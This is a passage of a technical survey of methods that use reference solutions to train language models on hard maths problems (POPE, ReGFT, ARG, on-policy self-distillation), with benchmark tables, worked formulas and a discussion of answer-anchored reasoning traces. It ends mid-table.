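
The prefix is only in the prompt, so the model never trains on its words. The guided attempts receive rewards in the usual way, so they need no separate filter.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
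|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

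All these scores are for unguided problems. HMMT is another school mathematics competition. POPE helped most on the hard problems when the training set also contained many easy ones. It protected progress on the hard problems and kept the AIME gains that came from the easy ones. Dilution can't explain this result, because the guided versions also take up training time.

POPE trained on the hard problems, so AIME and HMMT are better tests of general ability. With a thousand easy problems added to the training set, POPE gained 3.4 points on HMMT and almost nothing on AIME. These tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

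The second row of the table shows that ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, which it could do only by finding some correct solutions unaided. A problem that the model solves 0.57% of the time has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. The selection of hard problems therefore probably included many that the model solved very rarely, along with others it couldn't solve at all.

### Why guided practice transfers

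POPE rewards the model for finishing solutions that someone else began, yet the model also gets better at starting them. Qu and colleagues suggest that the prefix puts the model in a promising position, from which it learns how to finish. When it later works unaided, it only has to reach a similar position, because it already knows how to finish from there.

The model would still be unlikely to reach a similar position if it had to reproduce the prefix word for word. But reasoning models often go back, restate earlier steps and check them. In a guided attempt, the model therefore reworks parts of the prefix in its own words, starting closer to the original question, so guided and unguided attempts overlap more.

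To test this explanation, the team instructed the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the partial solution. The model got better at guided problems, but its pass@32 on the unguided versions fell, as expected if restating the prefix helps with transfer. The new instruction may have changed the traces in other ways too, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

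The team also compared the two models' unguided traces on one problem, where the task is to find the largest possible value of a sum of fractions. The reference solution begins by choosing terms that shrink rapidly. The model trained with the original instruction considered making later terms very small, while the other model tried making all the terms equal. Neither wrote down the solution's sequence, so at most the general idea transferred.

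### Does the transfer hold for smaller models?

In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of POPE on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, using 595 MATH problems that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts. The table shows average accuracy on three other sets of maths problems.

| Average pass@1 | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
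|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| POPE, reimplemented | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| OC-GRPO | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

POPE's lead over GRPO was 2.5 points in the largest model and 0.3 in the smallest. Two other prefix methods, PrefixRL and BREAD, scored slightly below GRPO in both smaller models. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models are less able to transfer what they learn with guidance. The results for the smaller models come from one training run each, so differences of half a point are weak evidence.

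Guided training rewards a different skill from the one the model needs when it works without guidance. OC-GRPO addresses this by multiplying each token's update by the token's probability without the guidance divided by its probability with it. STaR leaves out the same kind of ratio.

An exact correction applied to a whole attempt would remove most of what guidance adds. Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time unaided and 40% of the time with a prefix. Agrawal and colleagues prove that guided successes would then keep, on average, 1/400 of their weight. The average update would equal the unaided gradient, which is tiny for such a question. OC-GRPO avoids this by correcting each token separately, so the parts of a successful attempt that don't depend on the prefix keep nearly their full weight.

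The correction improved the benchmark scores but not always accuracy on the hard training problems. In the 3-billion-parameter model, POPE raised accuracy on those problems, which the model had practised with guidance, from 0.3% to 6.1%, while OC-GRPO reached only 1.3%. However, POPE improved this model's performance on new problems less than OC-GRPO did.

### ReGFT: collecting solutions before RL

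Wu and colleagues use the reference solution before RL, in a step called reference-guided fine-tuning (ReGFT). They give the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human-written solution as a hint but, unlike POPE, ask it to solve the problem from the beginning. A program keeps the traces that reach the right answer and removes the hint. They then fine-tune the model on these traces and its correct unaided ones, using only problems that it originally solved less than a quarter of the time. Finally, they train the model with RL, using DAPO.

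This is close to STaR's second attempt, but with a much longer hint. The final answer is usually in the missing 20%, so the model can't simply copy it, which makes checking the answer more informative than in STaR.

The training set was OmniMath, with 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 64 attempts at each problem with the hint and 64 without it. It solved 70.8% of the problems at least once with the hint and 68.6% without. It solved 5.9% of the problems, about 260, only with the hint, and 3.6% only without it. Some of the difference between the two sets of solved problems is chance, since two unaided runs of 64 attempts wouldn't solve exactly the same problems either.

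Even with most of a solution as a hint, the model solved fewer than one in five of the problems it had never solved unaided. Wu and colleagues give two reasons. The model couldn't always follow solutions that used advanced methods, and the answer checker couldn't reliably grade open-ended answers and proofs. Some attempts marked wrong may therefore have been correct.

Fine-tuning raised pass@64 on the training problems from 68.6% to 72.5%. A comparison method called ReFT, which fine-tuned only on correct unaided traces, reached 70.2%. After RL, the differences on new problems were as follows:

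| Accuracy after RL | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 16 attempts per question | 63.2% | 54.3% | 36.1% |
| ReFT, then DAPO, 16 attempts | 66.2% | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| ReGFT, then DAPO, 16 attempts | 67.0% | 56.7% | 37.4% |
| DAPO, 64 attempts per question | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| ReFT, then DAPO, 64 attempts | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| ReGFT, then DAPO, 64 attempts | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

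With 64 attempts per question, ReGFT improved on DAPO alone by 0.5 to 2.9 points. Raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 improved DAPO by 3.7 to 6.2 points. The total number of attempts per training step stayed the same, because the team cut each batch from 512 questions to 128. More attempts per question therefore helped more than the worked solutions did, though using both gave the best results.

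ReFT is the fairest baseline for judging the hints, since it also fine-tunes on the model's own writing. ReGFT beat it in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. ReGFT also kept its lead on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME when the models had many more attempts at each test problem, which suggests that the guided traces helped the model find some solutions it would otherwise have missed.

### ARG: how much of the solution to reveal

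POPE uses the shortest prefix that produces one successful attempt, and ReGFT always reveals 80% of the worked solution. A longer prefix makes success more likely, but it gives the model less freedom and makes more of the trace someone else's writing. Wang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), chooses the length using a rule they derived.

The ideal training distribution in the ARG paper, ν, contains correct traces in the proportions in which the model itself writes them. It is the exact posterior, with the final answer counted as part of the trace. ARG approximates ν by having the model continue from the first t tokens of the reference solution, r. If the continuation reaches the right answer, ARG keeps the prefix and continuation as one trace. Otherwise it uses all of r.

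Let Q_t be the distribution of the traces that this procedure produces. Two quantities determine how far it is from the ideal:

- d_t is the probability that the continuation succeeds and differs from the reference.
- S_t is the surprisal of the rest of the reference, −log π(rest of r | x, prefix), which is large when the model would be unlikely to write it.

The theorem states that

KL(Q_t ‖ ν) = log(μ/π(r|x)) − d_t S_t + (1 − d_t) log(1 − d_t)

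The first term is the distance from the ideal when training on the reference alone. A successful continuation, which happens with probability d_t, reduces that distance by S_t because the model has replaced the unfamiliar ending with its own. The last term always lies between −1/e (about −0.37) and 0, so the prefix with the largest d_t S_t is within 0.37 of the best possible choice.

Suppose a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, and the whole reference solution has a surprisal of 200. Training on the reference alone would give a distance of 193.1.

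| Prefix | Surprisal left, S_t | Chance of a new correct ending, d_t | d_t S_t | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 192.9 |
| Half the surprisal | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 172.9 |
| Three-quarters | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 167.7 |
| Nearly everything | 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 188.4 |

The longest prefix succeeds most often but is a poor choice because it leaves the model almost nothing to write. Revealing three-quarters of the solution is best. If the half-length prefix succeeded 30% of the time instead of 20%, its product would be 30, and revealing half would be better.

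Even the best choice here is far from the ideal. More attempts from the same prefix would reduce the distance only to about 144, because every accepted trace would still begin with words that the model almost never writes. This matters more for ARG than for POPE, since ARG trains the model to write the prefix as well as the continuation.

### How ARG learns from its attempts

Estimating d_t for every prefix of every question would take too many attempts. ARG instead learns one set of preferences for all questions. It chooses among three levels, which leave the model all, half or a quarter of the reference's surprisal. A correct new continuation earns a score equal to the fraction left, S_t/S_0, and anything else earns zero. The average score at a level is therefore d_t S_t/S_0, and ARG learns to choose levels with higher scores more often.

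In the experiments, ARG intervened only when all eight ordinary attempts at a question had failed. It then made eight more, each at a sampled level. Up to four correct traces could replace failures in the group, but at most one could come from a prefix. If none of the new attempts succeeded, the reference solution replaced one failure.

Late in the training of Qwen3-8B, attempts succeeded 44% of the time when a quarter of the surprisal was left and 24% when half was left. But the average score was higher with half left (0.099 versus 0.080), and ARG shifted towards revealing less.

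Wang and colleagues trained on about 11,000 problems and tested on 150 new ones from five competitions, sampling 12 responses per test problem. They compared ARG with BREAD and with LUFFY, which adds reference solutions to the group as extra attempts.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, pass@12 | Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | Qwen3-8B, pass@12 | Qwen3-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 38.4% | 62.7% | 34.8% |
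| LUFFY | 64.7% | 38.7% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
| BREAD | 66.7% | 43.3% | 67.3% | 42.7% |
| ARG | 67.3% | 41.1% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

ARG had the highest pass@12 with both models, but it beat BREAD by just one question with the 4B model and four with the 8B model. BREAD had slightly higher average accuracy with both. The results are stronger evidence for using prefixes than for ARG's way of choosing them.

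An ablation gives the theory some support. When the team scored every success equally, ignoring surprisal, Qwen3-8B favored longer prefixes and found correct traces for more of the failed groups (65% instead of 60%), but its pass@12 fell from 70.0% to 64.0%. In the 4B model, both versions favored the longest prefix for most of training and found correct traces equally often. Their pass@12 still differed by four points, so some of the difference may be variation between runs.

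Another comparison raises the same concern. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B eight extra unaided attempts at each failed question and added any successes to the group. According to their theory, these traces are ideal to learn from, but pass@12 was 60.0%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO without the extra attempts. Either adding traces this way does some harm, or single runs vary by several points. The extra attempts succeeded in about a third of the failed groups, so many of those questions were only moderately hard.

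### When a bare answer is enough

None of these teams compared a bare answer with a worked solution on the same hard problems, so the evidence comes from different experiments. A bare answer seems to be enough when it reveals much of the working, as in Countdown, where the answer was an expression. It can also be enough when the model knows the necessary facts or methods but makes a mistake that the answer would expose. Developers can test whether a bare answer is enough, with little compute, by running Korman's forward-consistency test on the model's own explanations of the answer.

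If those explanations rarely work, as will often happen with olympiad problems that have numerical answers, the natural next step is to give the model a partial solution. It has to contain the step the model is missing but can otherwise be brief.

Questions that the model already solves occasionally may need neither. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini suggest two techniques for each problem, such as "generating functions", without solving it. During training, the model received one of these suggestions in about half its attempts. Trained this way with eight attempts per question, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for GRPO with eight attempts and 48.7% for GRPO with 32. Randomly chosen suggestions worked better than those that had proved most useful for each problem, so the benefit seems to come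 from trying more varied approaches.

Even with complete solutions in the prompt, the model that Agrawal and colleagues tested still failed on hard MATH problems about a fifth of the time. Qu and colleagues expect guidance to fail on problems that require knowledge the model doesn't have. They think such problems may need training targets derived from the solution itself, but it is an open question how to construct those targets without the damage that direct imitation causes.

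## On-policy self-distillation: a model that has seen the solution grades each token

Models often learn badly from imitating a worked solution, so on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) uses the solution to grade the model's own writing. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives one model two roles. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training, with the reference solution in its prompt. At each point in the attempt, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

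In STaR, ExPO and RAVR, the model writes traces with the answer in view and then learns to write them unaided. In OPSD, the student writes its attempt without seeing the solution, and the teacher, which does see it, only grades the attempt. The teacher's prompt asks it to understand the solution and then solve the problem its own way, but the text that follows the prompt is the student's attempt, so a single pass through the model grades every token.

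### How the teacher grades an attempt

Let r be the reference solution, h_n the part of the attempt before token n, π the student and π₀ the starting model. For an attempt of N tokens,

loss = (1/N) Σ_n KL( π₀(·|x,r,h_n) ‖ π(·|x,h_n) )

Suppose the student has reached a total that counts every case twice, and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Teacher × log(teacher/student) |
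|---|---|---|---|
| "So" (accept the total) | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| "Divide" (halve it) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| "Wait" (check it) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

The last column adds up to a loss of 1.04. The update changes the student's raw score for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's: −0.50 for "So", +0.60 for "Divide" and −0.10 for "Wait". The student learns to write "Divide" more often, even if it wrote "So" this time. It also learns to write "Wait" less often, although stopping to check might have caught the mistake.

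A version that uses fewer computing resources scores only the token the student wrote, with a reward of log(teacher/student), which is −1.25 for "So" and +1.95 for "Divide". With Qwen3-4B, pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 82.1% for this version and 84.1% for the full distribution.

The cheaper version makes it easier to see what an ideal grade would be. If the teacher followed the exact posterior, Bayes' rule would make the reward for token n

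log [ P(y\*|x, h_n, token n) / P(y\*|x, h_n) ]

The ideal grade is the change in the log-probability of reaching the reference answer, and its sum over a whole trace is log(s(z)/μ). It would work no matter how rare success is, unlike VinePPO's estimate, which is zero when every continuation fails.

The real teacher is a model with a solution in its prompt, so its probabilities need not have this meaning. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes earlier findings that the teacher's probabilities track the reference solution more closely than correctness. Much of its guidance is on punctuation and common function words, and the loss per token looks the same on right and wrong attempts.

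Zhao and colleagues found a similar imbalance. In their chosen setup with Qwen3-8B, the average divergence was 0.79 on words of style and reasoning, such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", and 0.06 on mathematical words. They therefore cap the amount that each possible next token can add to the loss, which kept training from collapsing. But a term above the cap is constant, so it has no gradient. With a cap of 0.06, the example's large disagreement over "Divide" would have no effect on the update, and the remaining terms would make "Divide" slightly less likely.

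### Can it pass the sampling barrier?

OPSD can in principle learn from problems the model almost never solves, because even a failed attempt gets a grade on every token. Suppose a solution takes ten successive decisions and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts, so GRPO would almost never have a success to learn from. With OPSD, every attempt reaches the first decision, half reach the second on the right path, and so on, so the teacher grades about two useful decisions per attempt. As the early decisions improve, later attempts get further.

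This works only if the teacher favors the right decision at each point. The teacher also can't show the student a different approach, because it can only suggest a different next token. After 500 tokens of a hopeless approach, the best next token may be only the first step in abandoning it. Zhao and colleagues graded attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, so the student got no guidance on later decisions. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens brought no consistent gain, perhaps because later tokens are easy for the teacher to predict from what the student has already written.

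*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) points out that finding a mistake can also take explicit reasoning, and the teacher doesn't write any. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher cannot give meaningful guidance on a problem that is too hard for it to understand even with the solution.

Even a teacher that understands the solution may not help the student improve. *PAST* (2026) proves that a teacher can solve the task every time and still give the student nothing to learn. In its example, the student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, which happens 0.2% of the time with ten bits. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that bit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the string itself. But the student can't know its last bit in advance. The teacher recommends all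 zeros half the time and all ones the other half, which averages to the coin flips the student already produces.

A reference solution stays the same across attempts, so a student could at least memorize an arbitrary choice in it, but this wouldn't help with new questions.

### Results and cost

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 maths problems with solutions. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 responses per problem.

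| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best checkpoints | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best checkpoints | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO only with the smallest model. With the other two, its lead was less than a point, and it disappears if one uses OPSD's final checkpoint instead of picking the best one for each test. Training for more than 100 steps could make accuracy collapse.

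The saving in computation is much larger. OPSD used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per question, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) later reported that 100 steps of OPSD on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 1 hour 26 minutes, while 500 steps of GRPO took 12 and a half hours.

Within 100 steps, more than half of GRPO's batches in Zhao and colleagues' experiments had no variation in reward. That count includes groups in which every attempt was right, so it doesn't show that OPSD learned from questions the model always failed. Zhao and colleagues did not test those questions separately.

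### Does the teacher need the right solution?

In the setup that worked best, the teacher had another advantage besides seeing the solution. It graded in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes long exploratory reasoning, while the student wrote in non-thinking mode, in which the model answers more directly. Adding a solution also changes the prompt's style and length, which could affect the teacher's probabilities regardless of the solution's content.

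Two papers from August 2026 tried to separate these effects. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it not to treat the solution as a hint. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the same three competitions rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher saw the matching solutions, and to 41.4% when it saw the unrelated ones. The starting score was low because both teacher and student were in non-thinking mode.

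They ran more controls with Qwen3-4B, again with both copies in non-thinking mode.

| What the teacher saw besides the question | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| (No training) | 18.7% |
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to various other maths problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| That solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
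| A longer version of that solution | 26.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The right answer alone | 15.3% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

The right solution was therefore unnecessary, and even a wrong one worked well. But the context still affected the responses. After training with the physics solutions, many responses became repetitive and never finished. With the 1 + 1 example, the average response was about three times as long as with the algebra solution.

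Shrestha and Tessier (2026) compared both teacher modes in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their students worked in non-thinking mode throughout. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on four tests after training on each dataset.

| Teacher | After training on maths | After training on science |
|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 35.6% | 52.8% |
| Non-thinking, right solution | 59.5% | 53.3% |
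| Non-thinking, solution to another problem | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Thinking, right solution | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Thinking, no solution | 60.3% | 60.8% |

With a thinking teacher, adding the solution made little difference at this size. Shrestha and Tessier also split the teacher's pull on the student into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

Here T is the teacher with the solution, N is the teacher without it, and S is the student. The first part, which comes from the solution, made up 46% of the total in maths and 39% in science, so the solution changed the guidance considerably but did not improve the result.

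The student's predictions moved more in line with the second part, which suggests it was recovering skills from the model's thinking mode. But directions built from other problems matched the student's changes about as well, so the match isn't proof. The scores also fit the recovery explanation. The best Qwen3-8B student reached 71.9% on AIME 2024 without thinking, while the untrained model scored 75.8% with thinking in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

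Showing the teacher the solution did sometimes help smaller models. With a thinking teacher, it improved scores on all three maths competitions at 4 billion parameters (4B) and on two at 1.7B. In science, it didn't help the 4B model, and the 1.7B model did better without it on all three tests. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), published in November, found the opposite in maths. Students whose teacher saw only the problem scored 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 higher at 8B, with no clear difference at 1.7B. Both August papers trained each condition once, so variation between runs may explain some of the disagreement.

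The results with non-thinking teachers need particular caution because Shrestha and Tessier capped the loss at one ten-millionth for those runs. If their code follows the published formula, this cap removes nearly every token that the teacher rates higher than the student does. The remaining terms tend to push the student away from the teacher, which could explain why an unrelated solution did better than the right one.

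A similar cap would also explain the last row of the Ichihara table. A teacher with the same weights, mode and question as the student should leave the student roughly unchanged, yet accuracy fell from 18.7% to 0.8%. The thinking-teacher runs used a higher cap of 0.06, so they are better evidence about what a solution adds.

### How much of the solution to show

In *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the correct solution but varied how much of its reasoning they showed the teacher, always including the final answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, half the reasoning worked better than all of it across three training runs. The full reasoning worked best for easy problems, and the answer alone worked best for hard ones.

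OPSD's student never sees the solution, unlike POPE's student, which can read the solution prefix. A detailed solution may therefore lead OPSD's teacher to recommend steps that the student can't yet use. To address this, Han and colleagues trained a small controller to adjust how much solution detail the teacher sees during training, based on how much the student improved afterwards. It beat OPSD by 1.0 point at 1.7B parameters, 2.1 at 4B and 2.3 at 8B.

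*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the solution with short descriptions that a larger model wrote in advance. Each description named a strategy, framed the problem without giving a method, or stated only the problem's category. The table shows the average of the best scores on the three competitions.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
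|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Averaged over three training runs, students whose teacher saw the problem's category outscored those whose teacher saw the full solution by 1.0 point at 4B and 0.5 at 8B, with no difference at 1.7B. A category gives almost no information about how to solve a problem, and the teacher was again in thinking mode, so these results are compatible with most of the gain coming from thinking mode. A student whose teacher saw only the question would have tested this directly, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

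The full solution also produced the largest initial gap between teacher and student in every model, but it didn't produce the best student at 4B or 8B, so a larger initial gap doesn't necessarily lead to a better student.

Saadi and Wang showed that replacing one correct solution with another could substantially change the teacher's probabilities at the same point in the same attempt, so the student's training target can depend on which solution the teacher sees. Their method, Monte Carlo Privileged Distillation (MCPD), makes four copies of one reference solution, hides a random 30% of the tokens in each (40% for one model), and averages the teacher's four distributions. If "Divide" has a probability of 0.9 with one copy and 0.5 with the other three, its target is 0.6. They prove that this average is the single target that minimizes the expected forward KL over the partial copies.

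On 80.4% of 500 problems, averaging made the teacher less sensitive to which of two solutions it saw. MCPD's average accuracy on the competitions was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than OPSD's in four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In a 7B model, OPSD scored 40.1%, MCPD with one partial copy of the solution scored 40.3%, and MCPD with four copies scored 41.2%, so most of the gain came from averaging. MCPD uses only one solution per training question. Averaging over several different solutions might make the teacher depend even less on the one it sees, but most datasets don't supply them.

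### Fewer checks and expressions of doubt

A model with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to change its approach, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 problems that it solved only some of the time. Without a solution in the prompt, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and used ten words that express doubt a total of 182.5 times. With a full solution that included the exploratory reasoning, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses of those words. The number of uses per thousand tokens fell by about two-thirds.

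They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided responses and to 20.2% with the solution-guided ones. The guided responses were also much shorter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Models wrote correct traces without seeing a solution, under an instruction to express no doubt. After fine-tuning on 800 of their own traces, Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The test has only 30 questions, so the first model went from five correct answers to one and the second from four to two.

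Kim and colleagues also tested SDPO, a close relative of OPSD, on a broad set of maths problems. With full solutions, SDPO lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40% of its starting value, while GRPO raised it slightly. Solutions without the exploratory reasoning did less damage. To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause, they penalized the ten words during GRPO training, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. Penalizing any set of common words might do some harm, so a comparison with neutral words would strengthen this test.

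The same training can work well on narrower tasks. In chemistry, where the dataset had only six main types of question, SDPO beat GRPO with shorter responses. When trained on 128 or fewer maths problems, SDPO also quickly reached high training scores, but its performance on new problems suffered. Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt is mostly redundant on familiar problems and useful on unfamiliar ones.

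Models that already reason at length are especially vulnerable. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with OPSD, and average accuracy on the three competitions fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points in all five. These losses appeared when responses could be up to about 38,000 tokens long. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models matched or outperformed the originals.

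These students wrote in thinking mode during training, unlike those in the original OPSD experiments. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when thinking was on during training, but was 59.0% when it was off. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a related method, with losses of 8 to 11 points when thinking was on.

To isolate the solution's effect, Kaur and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B. When the teacher was not shown the solution, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher was shown it, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%, and the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9. In one attempt that ended correctly, the teacher with the solution assigned the word "but" about three-millionths of the probability the student did. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing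 it the full solution.

Lin and colleagues interpret the less frequent use of "wait" under RAVR as less hesitation, but under on-policy self-distillation, the decline came with lower accuracy. As Kaur and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish the cause. Across their five models, words for checking became 17% less frequent per token, while words for backtracking and hedging fell by less than 5%.

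According to Kaur and colleagues, recent updates to OPSD try to fix this problem by switching off the teacher's feedback on words that signal deliberation. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the teacher's internal activations to encourage reconsideration and discourage references to the solution. This improved accuracy over ordinary OPSD on AIME and HMMT, returned reconsideration to the original model's level, and stopped the rise in cases where the student cited a reference it had never seen.

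However, more doubt isn't always better. Tian and colleagues found that 4B and 8B students trained with shorter hints backtracked less than those trained with full solutions, and tended to be more accurate. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GRPO also made Qwen3-8B express less doubt in thinking mode, while its accuracy on new problems stayed roughly stable.

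## When the trace is written to fit the answer

Seeing the answer changes how often a model expresses doubt. It can also make the argument itself worse, in at least three ways that the usual checks miss.

### Three faults on one problem

Suppose the question asks for the smallest prime factor of 2,021. The answer is 43, because 2,021 = 43 × 47 and both of those numbers are prime. Someone who didn't know this could try the primes in order, and thirteen of them would fail before 43 worked. A model with 43 in its prompt could write any of these traces instead:

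- Stating the answer early: "The smallest prime factor is 43, because 43 × 47 = 2,021 and both factors are prime."
- Choosing a step that requires the answer: "First I'll divide 2,021 by 43. That gives 47. Both numbers are prime, so the answer is 43."
- Arguing backward: "2,021 ends in 1, so its factors must end in 3 and 7. They must also be close to its square root, which is about 45. So the answer is 43."

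The early statement and the lucky division are both correct, but a model can't learn how to find 43 from either. The backward argument is worse, because a model would learn false rules from it that happen to give 43. The same rules give 43 for 2,001, which also ends in 1 and has almost the same square root, but the smallest prime factor of 2,001 is 3.

An answer check, a utility score and Korman's forward-consistency test all accept these three traces, because each trace ends by naming 43. Utility and forward consistency can catch a trace that relies on the answer without stating it, such as one that says only that the marked option fits, because that trace doesn't lead to the answer once the mark is removed.

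A stricter utility score would use only the part of each trace before the first mention of 43. Nothing useful would remain of the early statement, and "First I'll divide 2,021 by" wouldn't help a model that lacks the answer. The backward argument would probably still pass, because its false rules point to 43 before the number appears. Exposing it would require checking the reasoning or trying the argument on a second number.

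Another approach is to compare how probable each step is with and without the answer in the prompt. This would flag the lucky division, but it would also flag good ideas. The quickest solution is to notice that 2,021 = 45² − 2² = (45 − 2)(45 + 2). A model that hasn't seen the answer may rarely think of that, and it is the kind of step these methods are meant to teach. Choosing a step with hindsight is a fault only if the question gives no reason to try it, and probabilities alone can't show whether it does.

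### Measuring how much the answer shapes a trace

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the answer's influence on the trace in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Reverse chain-of-thought generation is their term for writing a trace that connects a question to a known answer. Post-hoc rationalization means justifying that answer instead of deriving it.

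Their "answers" are much longer than a number. They took 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots on the LMArena website, and had Qwen3-Max write and repeatedly improve a response to each one. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote reasoning that led to the response. They call the response's influence on this reasoning "anchoring" and measure it in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's content words that also appear in the trace. Words from the question don't count, and rarer words count more.
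- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, when the response is added to the prompt. The experiments measured it at five points in each trace.
- Probabilistic anchoring is 1 − log P(response | question, trace) / log P(response | question), with negative values set to zero. It is the fraction of the response's surprisal that the trace removes.

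Lexical anchoring can show that a trace states the answer outright, and trajectory anchoring can show that some steps depend on knowing the answer. Neither measures whether the argument is valid, so an argument built backward from the answer can score well on both.

Trajectory anchoring can also miss cases where the answer changes the model's next step but not how certain the model is about it. If the model is 95% sure it should try 3 next when it hasn't seen the answer, and 95% sure it should try 43 when it has, the entropy is about the same in both cases, so the measure shows almost no influence. KL divergence would detect the change. Peng and colleagues used it as an additional check, and it ranked the methods in broadly the same order.

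Probabilistic anchoring doesn't work as a measure of leakage for short answers, because good reasoning should make the answer predictable. In the counting problem, the sound trace would score 97%, the bare assertion 100% and the lucky guess 30%. RAVR's improvement score rewards nearly the same quantity that Peng and colleagues try to reduce. Probabilistic anchoring makes more sense for long responses, where a trace that makes the exact wording predictable has probably copied some of it.

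| How Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the trace | Trajectory anchoring (× 100) | Probabilistic anchoring | Traces low on both |
|---|---|---|---|
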